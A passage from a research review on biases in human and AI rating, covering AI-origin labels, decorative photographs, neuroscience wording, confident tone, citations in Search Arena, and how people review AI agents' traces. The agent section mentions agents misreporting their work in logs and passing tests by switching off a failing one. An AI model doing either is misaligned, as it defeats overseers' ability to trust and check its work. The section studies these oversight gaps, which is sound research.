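The pattern also does not hold for all pictures. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which more than 11,000 readers of a blog judged 50 artworks, 26 of them AI-made. Respondents judged 42% of the AI-made pictures and 63% of the human-made ones to be human-made, although the organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious defects. The effect appears for white faces and for poems but not for paintings, so it depends on more than the medium.

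### Belief in false stories

*Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) tested what communication researchers call the realism heuristic, the common expectation that people believe video more readily than text because it resembles the world more closely. The study used false stories about two subjects and had 982 participants in the United States. They found text, AI-generated material and video equally credible for the disappearance of flight MH370, but found video more credible than text or images for the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

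The researchers link the advantage of video to footage taken out of context, which can serve as plausible evidence for a false claim. This mechanism differs from the realism of a synthetic image. With only two topics, the experiment can't establish which property of the Ukraine story mattered. But it shows that even the direction claim, the weakest form of transfer, can hold for one topic and fail for another.

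The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-generated misinformation by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium. The analysis covered 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. In more recent experiments, participants found AI-generated text more credible but were more sceptical of false visuals, including deepfakes.

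Two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), go further in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*. They write that false AI text now often seems more accurate and credible to people than truthful information. They attribute the growing doubt about images to public awareness of crude fakes, such as pictures of hands with seven fingers.

The trend is plausible, but it comes from comparing different experiments. Newer experiments usually have newer generators, other topics and other participants, so a difference between years could come from any of these. Sixty effects are also few once they are divided between media, years and kinds of countermeasure. Visual fakes lost credibility even though image generators improved over the same period, which suggests that people's beliefs about a medium can outweigh its realism. If so, findings about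 pictures from a few years ago may not even predict how people respond to pictures now.

### The same label on pictures and on prose

A label such as "made by AI" is the only surface feature that an experimenter can move between images and text almost unchanged.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) pooled experiments in which people were told that AI had been involved in an artwork. The label had a small negative effect on perception of basic visual qualities (16 effects from six studies) and on emotion and liking (94 effects from 27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on judgments of meaning, including skill, creativity and profundity (49 effects from 26 studies). The experiments in *Defending humankind*, with 1,708 participants in total, similarly suggest that people preferred the same artwork less when it carried an AI label because they found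 it less creative and felt less awe.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that the effect was stronger among older participants and in online experiments, and that it nearly disappeared in some settings. De Rooij told Dolan that many of the experiments had presented AI as an artist working alone, but that artists usually use it as a material. Those experiments may therefore overstate the bias against AI art outside the laboratory.

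Two studies of text used nearly the same design. People chose the better of two passages, one by a human and one by AI, and saw no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), online workers compared rephrased encyclopedia paragraphs, news summaries and persuasive texts. In *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026), 556 people chose which passage better matched a given literary style. The human passages came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 ways, and GPT-4 wrote the AI versions. Haverals and Martin also gave the task to 13 AI models.

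| Task | Chose human text, no labels | Chose human text, correct labels | Chose human text, swapped labels | Chose text labelled human, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 67% |
| Summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 69% |
| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 66% |
| Literary style, people (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 57% |
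| Literary style, AI models (Haverals and Martin) | 50.6% | 70.2% | 35.9% | 67% |

The last column averages the two labelled conditions. Each text carries both labels equally often across these conditions, so differences in quality largely cancel, and 50% would mean that the label had no effect. Haverals and Martin report this bias as the gap between the two conditions, which was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for AI models. The same gap was 32 to 37 points in the other experiment. Zhu and colleagues describe their result as a preference of over 30%, but that figure is the relative increase from unlabelled to labelled choices. For rephrasing, a correct label raised the share choosing the human text from 48.8% to 64.8%, or 16 percentage points.

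Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI text in all four tasks, so quality can't explain why they preferred text labelled as human. The label bias therefore has the same direction for text as for images.

It is unclear why the bias was so much larger in one experiment than in the other. The human label in the literary task named Queneau and his translator, whose prestige should have strengthened the effect, yet the effect was weaker. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar bias, but only in AI models. The question raters were asked may matter more than the wording of the label. Matching a passage to Cockney dialect or to a sonnet gives a reader definite things to look for, while judging "readability" leaves more room for the label to influence the choice. The pay and motivation of the online workers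 may also have differed. Workers who saw no labels had to guess which text was human before choosing, so they too had been thinking about authorship.

### Separating what a face is from what people are told

An experiment that changes only the label cannot measure the effect of an image's real origin. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) varied label and origin separately. Thirty people each viewed 240 faces, half AI-generated and half real, which were labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human" or left unlabelled. The researchers recorded eye movements and electrical activity at the scalp.

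The N2, a brain response about a quarter of a second after a face appears, is associated with noticing a mismatch. The later P3 is associated with re-evaluating what one sees. Neither differed clearly between AI and real faces. The N2 was larger for faces with a label, most clearly when the label was correct, and the P3 was larger for faces with a false label. Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that the label, rather than the face's real origin, shapes how people process it.

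The evidence for the label's effect is weak. The P3 difference was 0.17 microvolts, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.36, and the N2 interval also included zero. The finding about real origin is firmer, because its intervals were narrow and centred near zero.

The choice of faces causes a larger problem. In a preliminary study, 169 people rated 320 AI-generated faces, and the researchers kept the 82 that people reliably recognised as artificial. Yet they interpret the main experiment as if viewers could not use the faces to judge their origin. If that were so, a false label could not conflict with what viewers saw, and false labels should have no effect of their own. Either the viewers noticed that some faces looked artificial, or the difference in the P3 is noise.

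The participants rated only whether each image was AI-made and how sure they were, so the experiment did not test whether a label changes how much people trust, like or prefer a face. The text experiments measured preference directly and swapped the labels, which separated real origin from stated origin. The evidence on this point is therefore better for text than for faces.

### What a wide prediction interval says about transfer

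In a meta-analysis of how consumers respond to AI labels, labels lowered responses slightly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval for the effect: −0.29 to −0.14). But the prediction interval runs from −1.20 to 0.78, so in a new, comparable setting a label could lower responses substantially, have no effect or raise them considerably.

Nearly all of this width comes from differences between settings. The true effects have a variance (τ²) of 0.25, so their standard deviation is 0.5, more than twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects are normally distributed, about a third of them are above zero, meaning that an AI label would improve people's responses in about a third of comparable settings.

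Comparing one experiment on pictures with one on text can't isolate the effect of the medium, because two settings drawn at random from this distribution would differ by more than half a standard deviation nearly half the time. If an AI label lowers the rating of a painting by 0.2 standard deviations and that of a news summary by 0.6, the difference is ordinary and might have arisen between two paintings.

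The effect of an AI label varied across the four text tasks. The share of choices for the text labelled human can be converted into standard deviations by assuming that each choice compares two independent, normally distributed impressions. The label's effect is then about −0.24 in the literary task, close to the consumer average, and −0.6 to −0.7 in the other three. The conversion is rough, and labels may have more influence when shown side by side than when one is shown alone. Still, all four values are within the prediction interval, and the smallest and largest differ by more than the consumer average differs from zero.

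To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 between pictures and text, one would need about 100 separate studies of each medium, even if every study were large enough to have no sampling error. This calculation assumes that settings vary as much within each medium as they do in the consumer data. A single experiment that uses the same label, question and participants for both media avoids most of this variation, so it would give better evidence about transfer than dozens of unrelated studies.

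In the IPIE's results on misinformation, labels lowered credibility modestly on average, but the effects varied widely with medium, design and context. Valenzuela and Herasimenka write that a badly designed label can have no effect or even backfire.

### Liking a work and guessing who made it

Outside experiments, text and pictures often come without a label, and people form their own beliefs about who made them. Chen and colleagues studied how those beliefs relate to liking, using the online art test and an earlier experiment on poems. They analysed both media in much the same way, so their study is one of the closest comparisons of the two.

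In the art test, 9,152 people named a favourite picture after judging whether each one was made by a human or by AI. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The difference was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how human each picture looked to people overall and how readily each person answered "human". The adjusted difference was almost the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) and human-made ones (22.4), so it did not come from people recognising famous paintings.

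Signal detection analysis shows the same pattern. For favourites, c was lower by 0.66, a large shift towards "human", while d′ was higher by only 0.16. People were more inclined to say that a person had made the pictures they liked, but were not much better at judging them.

The poetry data came from the 230 participants in Porter and Machery's experiment who had not been told who wrote the poems. They rated each poem before guessing its author. Each additional point in a poem's quality rating, on a seven-point scale, was associated with an 11.5-point rise in the chance of judging it human-written. This was true of both AI-written and human-written poems, although the AI poems received higher ratings.

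The association between liking a work and judging it human-made runs in the same direction for images and text, but its size can't be compared between them because choosing one favourite out of 50 is a different measure from a rating. The cause is also unclear. People may enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as evidence that a person did. They may also sense an intention behind the work, which raises both judgments, or want their answers to agree. The association appeared in both datasets even though the order of the questions differed. This counts against one simple version of the first explanation, in which people decide who made each work and then pick a favourite from those they judged human.

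Opinions about AI art provide some evidence for that explanation too. If believing in a human maker increases enjoyment, it should do so most for people who value human makers, and the association was larger among respondents who rated AI art lowest (24.8 points) than among those who rated it highest (16.6 points). Dislike of AI can't account for all of the association, since it was still substantial among people who liked AI art.

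In label experiments, a label gives every rater the same information about who made an item. Without a label, each rater makes their own guess, which is related to how good the item seems to them. Removing labels from a mixed set of human and AI work therefore removes the label bias, but raters still have beliefs about who made each item.

### Why a label bias should travel more easily than a perceptual one

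A perceptual bias depends on some feature of the item being rated. A paragraph has no equivalent of the facial proportions that make an AI portrait seem human, and a listener's knowledge of a voice does not help in judging a transcript. Predicting such a bias in text requires finding a textual feature that plays the same role, and people may respond to that feature with a different strength or even in the opposite direction.

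A label affects ratings through what people already believe about machines. Mitrevska and colleagues argue that a source label gives people a category for the item, not evidence about it. The belief that machines lack skill, feeling or intention can apply equally to a portrait and a poem. De Rooij's results fit this account because the label affected meaning more than perception of visual qualities, and questions about meaning arise in every medium.

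The account predicts the direction of a label bias better than its size. The bias should be larger for tasks where people think a human matters more, and they may think so more for a love poem than for a news summary. Yet the label had a larger effect on summaries than on literary style. The account also does not predict a bias every time the word "AI" is used. In the face experiment by Pearson and colleagues, the label described an adviser whose work participants did not have to admire, and they followed guidance attributed to AI about as often as guidance attributed to humans.

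### When raters know that everything is AI-made

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between two AI answers, and raters know that both come from AI. In the simple model of a rating, a surface feature affects a comparison only if the two outputs differ in it. A label bias of any size therefore has no effect on the choice when both answers carry the same label, on screen or in the rater's mind. If raters scored each answer separately, the label might lower every score by, say, half a point, but it would not change the order of the answers.

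An experiment on online rental profiles supports this reasoning. Jakesch and colleagues, as summarised by Mitrevska and colleagues, showed people identical human-written profiles and said that either a person or AI had written them. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles, which the researchers called the Replicant Effect. The experiment measured trust in a host rather than preference between answers, so it is indirect evidence for preference data, but it identifies the condition that matters, which is whether people believe the sources are mixed.

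Raters' beliefs about the mix of real and fabricated items have to come from their instructions. Raters are unlikely to infer the mix from the items, judging by the third experiment of Groh and colleagues, in which fabricated speeches made up either 20% or 80% of what people saw. After accounting for whether each speech was real, participants in the 80% group called speeches fabricated slightly less often than those in the 20% group.

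The bias can return wherever the rated items differ in origin, such as when a developer asks raters to compare a model's answer with a human expert's reference answer, or mixes human-written examples into a set of model outputs. Labelling only some of the items does not solve the problem. In research on warning labels that Mitrevska and colleagues review, unlabelled items gained credibility when others carried a warning. Experiments that contrast "AI" with "human" are also no basis for predicting how raters respond to the names of two rival AI systems, because both names indicate AI.

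Language models, which many developers now use to score outputs, are exposed to the same problem. In the literary experiment, AI models favoured the human label more strongly than people did. In a second experiment, 14 models each judged stories by all 14, and the gap between swapped and correct labels was 25.8 points, whichever model had written the AI text. A line about the author left in the prompt could therefore change the score such a judge gives.

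Zhu and colleagues warn that raters' preference for text they perceive as human could distort RLHF. In ordinary preference data both answers have the same label, so labels can't cause this distortion. But raters who know that AI wrote both answers could still choose the one whose style sounds more human. That would be a bias towards a feature of the text itself, so telling raters where the answers came from would not cancel it.

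## Surface features that raters of written answers treat as evidence

An AI label can't affect which of two AI-written answers a rater prefers, but the wording of the answers can. Realism seems to have a similar effect in pictures, since people believed false headlines more when they found the accompanying image realistic. The counterpart in prose would be a feature that makes an answer feel true without supporting it. Psychologists have tested both pictures and words in two lines of research, on decorative photographs and on brain scans, and the two gave different results.

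### Photographs and descriptions that prove nothing

People more often accept the claim that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches when it appears beside a photograph of macadamia nuts, even though the photograph is no evidence for it. Psychologists call this effect truthiness, and Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) report several replications of it in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*.

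In the original experiments, students saw the names of celebrities, half of them with a photograph of the person at work, and had about three seconds to judge a claim. Some students judged whether it was true that the person was alive, and others whether it was true that the person was dead. The photographs made students more inclined to answer "true" to both claims, which in signal detection terms is a shift in c. If students had taken the photograph as a sign of life, it should have made the claim that the person was dead less believable. Across four experiments with 48 to 92 students each, including one on trivia, the published test statistics imply that the average shift was about 0.2 to 0.5 times the standard deviation of the shift between students.

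One of these experiments replaced the photographs with verbal descriptions for half of its 54 students. The description of John Key, then prime minister of New Zealand, gave his sex, ethnicity and hair, and included the words "political leader" and "podium". Descriptions and photographs had similar effects, but with only about 27 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It is therefore better evidence that the bias has the same direction in both media than that it has the same size.

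The researchers propose that related details make a claim easier to imagine, and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. If that is right, details in an AI answer could have the same effect without any picture. For example, correctly naming a tower's town, architect and year of completion might make a wrong height more believable. Nobody in these experiments rated AI answers, so this is a prediction.

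The effect seems to be strongest where people know least. Photographs influenced claims about unfamiliar celebrities and difficult trivia more than familiar or easy items, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three experiments. A follow-up, *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013), reports that the influence lasts longer than the few seconds of the judgment. However, in *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, Bogart, Loftus and colleagues misled people about what they had seen, but adding photographs did not make them answer "true" more often.

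### Brain scans and words about the brain

The research on brain scans began with *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008), in which 156 students read short articles about invented studies, each containing an obvious error of reasoning. One article argued that because watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe, watching television improves mathematical ability. Students rated the reasoning higher when the article had a brain image than when it had a bar graph or no picture. They also rated the same text as better written when it came with either kind of picture.

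In a second experiment, a brain image did better than a colourful map of brain activity that was less recognisable as a brain, but the difference fell short of the usual two-sided 5% threshold. A third experiment used a real news article that claimed brain scans could detect criminals. The 108 students who read it agreed more with its conclusion when it came with a brain image. The effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations.

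Michael, Newman and colleagues (*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, 2013) tried to build on this finding but could not reproduce it. They then repeated the original study's third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with a total of 1,971 people. When they pooled their results with the original data, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original experiment.

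The results also varied little between experiments. The published figures give a prediction interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.25 points, so a comparable new experiment would probably find a smaller effect than the original, and possibly none.

Words about the brain raised ratings more than brain images did. Michael and colleagues also repeated a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which people rated bad explanations of psychological findings with or without irrelevant neuroscience. In five repetitions with 797 people, pooled with the original, the added neuroscience raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (0.23 to 0.57). The effect of the wording was about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with about 0.1 for the brain image.

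Michael and colleagues point out that the two experiments are not exact counterparts. The brain image accompanied an article that was already about brain scans, whereas the neuroscience wording was added to explanations that had contained no neuroscience. The article's text may already have impressed readers as much as neuroscience could, even without the image.

A fairer comparison adds the words and the pictures to the same explanations. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) did this in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, where 91 students each rated 18 explanations, some good and some circular. For example, people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it, and the circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Explanations appeared alone, with an irrelevant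 final sentence about the frontal lobes, or with both that sentence and a brain image. The sentence raised ratings of both good and circular explanations, and adding the image did not raise them further.

This design varies the quality of the explanation separately from the surface feature, so it can measure both a and b, the two coefficients needed to compare a bias across media. However, the image never appeared without the sentence, so the design does not test whether a brain image persuades people who have read nothing about the brain.

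The sentence about the brain also made explanations longer, and length alone can impress readers. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* reports an experiment with 322 participants, who found longer explanations more satisfying. But Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience persuaded students more than irrelevant material from social science or prestigious natural sciences did, so neither length nor scientific prestige explains the whole effect. Students who did well on tests of analytical thinking were no less susceptible. The researchers suspect that people regard the brain as the best explanation of anything mental. If so, the bias is limited to explanations of the mind, and a sentence about the brain wouldn't make an answer about tax law more persuasive.

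A later meta-analysis of 60 experiments found that adding neuroscience to explanations and other material had a mild average effect, which varied substantially. The effect was stronger for text than for brain images, stronger when the same person saw material with and without neuroscience, and stronger for ratings of satisfaction than for jury verdicts or judgments of how convincing something was. These stronger conditions resemble the rating of AI answers, where people usually see two answers side by side and say which they prefer.

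Brain images were originally found to persuade people, but that result failed to replicate. Neuroscience wording does persuade people, as the original image result would suggest, so anyone who predicted its effect from the failed replications would have been wrong. With decorative photographs, by contrast, pictures and words had similar effects. A bias found with pictures can therefore carry over to text or fail to, and finding no bias with pictures does not show that the equivalent words have no effect.

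Michael and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A brain scan may be no more helpful than an ink blot to someone who does not know where the frontal lobes are, while a photograph of a politician at a podium immediately gives a viewer something to think about. On this account, a feature's effect depends on whether it helps people make sense of a claim, whatever the medium.

### Confident tone and unnoticed errors

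In AI answers, a confident tone may be the closest counterpart to realism. Readers can easily tell how sure an answer sounds, even though they can't tell from the answer itself whether its facts are right. Hosking and colleagues varied tone by adding a hidden instruction to the prompt that told the language model to respond either cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable. Five models wrote a total of 1,500 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under these and other instructions.

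One group of online workers gave each output an overall score, another marked its errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone. The researchers themselves then checked a sample of 300 outputs for errors, because the instructions could also have changed how many errors the models made. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

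| Instruction on tone | Share with an error, according to raters | Share with an error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported about a third as many errors in confident answers as in cautious ones, but the researchers found about twice as many in the confident ones. The error rate raters reported was 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers and 9% for confident answers.

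The researchers' percentages are based on few answers. They match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 answers with no instruction on tone, and 14 in 57 confident answers. These samples are too small to establish that confident answers contained more errors, but they make it unlikely that confident answers were as much more accurate as the raters' figures implied. The researchers also acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

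A more serious difficulty is that the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Their errors might have been cruder and easier to spot, in which case raters would have caught more of them even if tone had no effect. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to take an answer with a known error, change only the words that express certainty, and show the two versions to different raters.

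Other results suggest that tone affects more than whether raters believe the facts in an answer. Raters reported repetition in 1.2% of the confident answers and the researchers in 10.5%, although a reader can see repetition without looking anything up. Raters also missed most cases in which a confident answer misrepresented the material in the request, reporting this in 2.6% of the confident answers while the researchers reported it in 19.3%. Confidence may give a good general impression, so that people look less hard for faults of any kind. The numbers for repetition are again small, since 10.5% of 57 answers is six.

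Assertiveness and complex language might both make an answer sound expert, but only assertiveness clearly changed how many factual errors raters noticed. Raters found factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those full of long words and technical terms, which is not a significant difference. The researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%, respectively.

Assertive answers also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68). Different people gave the two ratings, so a single rater's mood can't explain this, but better answers may deserve to sound more confident. The error counts are more informative because they suggest how tone could affect a score. In the simple model of a rating, confidence may distort scores mainly by making *a* smaller, because an error that nobody notices doesn't lower the score.

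Hosking and colleagues saw a possible result of this in trained models. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when their answers received the same quality scores. The two models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations are meant to guard against misplaced confidence by showing readers where to check, but they can also impress readers who never open the source. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Search Arena*, using a public website where people put questions to two anonymous AI models with web search and vote for the better answer. Between March and May 2025 they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries. The voters had asked the questions themselves, so they knew what they wanted but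 could not necessarily judge whether an answer was correct.

To see whether users cared what the cited pages said, the researchers took about 100 conversations from each of eight types of request and collected more than 20,000 of the cited web pages. A language model split every answer into claims and classified the page cited for each claim as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. Human experts checked some of these classifications. The researchers counted the three kinds of citation in each answer and added the counts to a statistical model of the votes.

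Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so raters favoured answers with more irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with more supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Labelling errors may partly explain why the two coefficients are similar. If the language model marked some supporting pages as irrelevant, the "irrelevant" count would include good citations, and its coefficient would move towards that of the supporting ones. The label also covered near misses. In examples, the researchers found sources on a neighbouring subject, claims that went slightly beyond the page, and connections that the model had made up. A user who glanced at such a source could reasonably think it fitted.

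The lack of an effect from contradicting citations also does not show that users noticed the contradictions. If they had, the coefficient would probably be negative.

The type of source also mattered, though less. After controlling for the number of citations, users favoured answers that cited technology sites (coefficient 0.073), community sites and blogs (0.061) and social media (0.057), and disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia (−0.071). The researchers looked at rejected answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. If so, users were sensibly judging relevance rather than showing prejudice against encyclopedias.

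### From a preference coefficient to a win rate

These coefficients come from the Bradley-Terry formula with one term added:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + β × d)

Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two AI models that wrote the answers, d is the difference between the answers in a feature such as length, and β is the preference coefficient for that feature. If the models are equally strong and d = 1, A wins with probability σ(β). For the length coefficient of 0.334, this is 1 / (1 + e^−0.334), or about 58%.

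| Feature in Search Arena | Preference coefficient | Win rate with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all requests | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, factual lookups | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citing Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

A win rate of 58% means eight more wins per hundred comparisons than an even split. That would rarely decide a single vote, but it can separate two models of similar quality on a leaderboard. An answer two units longer would win about 66% of the time.

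Miroyan and colleagues normalised each difference to put features with different ranges on a common scale, so the coefficients do not measure effects per word or per citation. The coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations therefore do not show which kind had the larger effect per citation. If irrelevant citations were less common and their number varied less between answers, each one could have carried more weight than a supporting citation.

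Earlier work on Chatbot Arena, the general-purpose site that hosts Search Arena, also found that users favour longer answers. A difference between two platforms' length coefficients need not mean that one platform's users care more about length, because the size of a coefficient also depends on how much answers on each site vary in length and how consistently people vote. Careless or idiosyncratic votes pull every coefficient towards zero. When the researchers asked three experts to judge 100 of the comparisons, the experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties, where guessing would give 50%.

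Dividing b by a would remove the effect of inconsistent voting, but Search Arena provides no a because nobody independently measured how correct each answer was. Miroyan and colleagues propose adding measures of factuality in later work. Vision Arena can't supply the image side of the comparison, because its users ask AI models questions about pictures and vote on the written answers. A length coefficient from that site would be another finding about text.

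### When a longer answer is a better one

Length and citations can reflect quality, since a longer answer can cover more of the question and an answer with many citations may come from a model that searched more thoroughly. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, so their coefficients don't establish the effect of adding words or citations to an otherwise unchanged answer. The strengths s_A and s_B account for each model's average quality, but a model answers some questions better than others, and its better answers may also be its longer ones.

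Several of the results fit this objection. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when it could take in more search results and 57.6% when it could take in fewer. The extra results gave it more to cite and probably more to say. The preference for length was less than half as strong for factual lookups as for all requests together, as one would expect if people want completeness when they ask for an analysis and brevity when they ask for a date. The number of citations made the most difference for analysis and no significant difference for requests for practical guidance. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, raters also preferred longer answers only until the answers became repetitive.

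In the most direct test, Miroyan and colleagues placed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the general-purpose site with and without web search, and hid the search version's citations. Users preferred the version with search in 143 of 544 comparisons and the version without it in 156, and declared a tie in the rest. For factual lookups, however, they significantly preferred the version with search. Search had improved those answers in a way that people could notice without seeing the sources, so at least some of the preference for answers with citations is probably a preference for better answers.

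In the same test, users leaned towards the version without search for requests to edit or process a text. That version used lists and headings more often (74.4% of a sample, against 56.4%). Neither the preference nor the difference in format was statistically significant, so this is only a reason to test the effect of format separately.

The objection is weaker for irrelevant citations, because a citation that does not support its claim can't make the claim more reliable. An answer with many of them could still be better for other reasons, such as covering more of the topic. Longer answers also contain more claims and so tend to have more citations of every kind. Unless the analysis also adjusted for length, some of the 0.273 could be due to length. An experiment could settle this by replacing the supporting links in an answer with irrelevant ones and changing nothing else.

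The experiments and the votes support claims of different strength. The experiments on neuroscience wording kept the explanation the same and added a sentence, so they show that irrelevant text can raise a rating. The experiment on tone also changed the content, so its ratings are informative only alongside a separate count of errors. Unlike the experiments, the votes come from real users asking their own questions, but they show only that longer answers with more citations tend to win.

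A rater who only reads answers can reasonably rely on length and citations, as long as they usually accompany quality. Training a language model on votes can break that connection, because the model can add an irrelevant citation without finding a source that supports its claim.

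## Errors people miss when they rate an agent's work

An AI agent's work comes with a record of what the agent did, which can run to dozens of steps and screenshots, while a written answer may come with only a few citations. In two experiments on web tasks, people who had the agent's record still missed about half of the wrong results, and some gave the record as their reason for accepting a wrong result.

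### What a rater of an agent sees

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its work on a task, including its steps, tool calls, screens and final result. The trace is the version a reviewer sees. In Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for a web-browsing agent, the trace contains the task, the agent's plan, a short text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find errors using this trace and other presentations of the same work.

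A viewer can take in a portrait at a glance and has nothing to judge beyond the picture. Reading an agent's trace takes minutes, and an early mistake can spoil every step after it. A trace also describes events that happened elsewhere, so it can be false. In one test, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items as added to a restaurant order, but the browser had added only two.

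A rater can judge an agent's process and its result separately, and one can be good when the other is bad. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can finish a task while leaking an access token into a log, or get its code to pass the tests by switching off the one that fails. Sensible steps can also end in a wrong answer. A developer who asks raters for a single score of "the agent's work" won't know whether they scored the process, the result or some mixture.

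### Wrong results from sensible plans

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave the agent three jobs at once and could intervene as it worked. Among completed attempts, the outcome was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

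Participants noticed some of these errors but accepted them. One saw that the agent had returned five of the six relevant recipes and thought this was probably good enough. Another noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. In the simple model of a rating, tolerated errors lower *a*, the weight of quality, just as overlooked errors do, but a clearer trace could only help with the overlooked ones.

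In the next study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before, judged whether the results of finished tasks were correct. They saw each result with one of three summaries of the agent's work:

- a flowchart of the main actions
- a short text in which each claim linked to a screenshot
- a checklist of what a correct answer required, with a list of the assumptions the agent had made

The full trace was always available as well. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

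| Summary shown | Wrong results judged correctly | Correct results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the process | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with cited evidence | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Across the three summaries, participants were right about 33 of 36 correct results but only 36 of 69 wrong ones. Counting each accepted correct result as a hit and each missed error as a false alarm gives a d′ of about 1.44 and a c of about −0.66. Participants could somewhat tell correct results from wrong ones, but they leaned strongly towards accepting results, even though two thirds were wrong. The figures are approximate because participants could also answer that they had too little information, and the researchers counted that answer as right for some tasks.

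Six of the 12 participants said they had accepted a wrong result because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical", and another that they would have followed a similar process themselves. Four participants accepted a wrong result because there was evidence for it. One of them had found supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of.

The ranking of the summaries is much less certain. Only three answers separate each summary from the next, and each summary came with its own set of tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have had the errors that were hardest to find. People with the checklist also took about a third longer and opened the full trace more often (eight times, against four with the flowchart and two with the cited text), so they may have caught more errors because they read more.

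### An interface that made people surer

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the checklist. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the result contradicted it, and a yellow question mark if its status was unknown. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the results were wrong. Participants could use a web browser, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

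The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in units of standard deviation and corrects for small samples. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a small difference that they do not consider meaningful (g = 0.18). When participants correctly identified a wrong result, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace (g = −0.65, 95% confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12). When they accepted a wrong result, they were more confident with the new interface (g = 0.85, interval from about zero to 1.88).

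The published averages also make it possible to work out how many judgments of each kind there were.

| Judgment | Confidence with ordinary trace (1 to 7) | Confidence with new interface (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct result | 5.05 (22 judgments) | 4.71 (24 judgments) |
| Accepted a wrong result | 3.64 (11 judgments) | 4.82 (11 judgments) |
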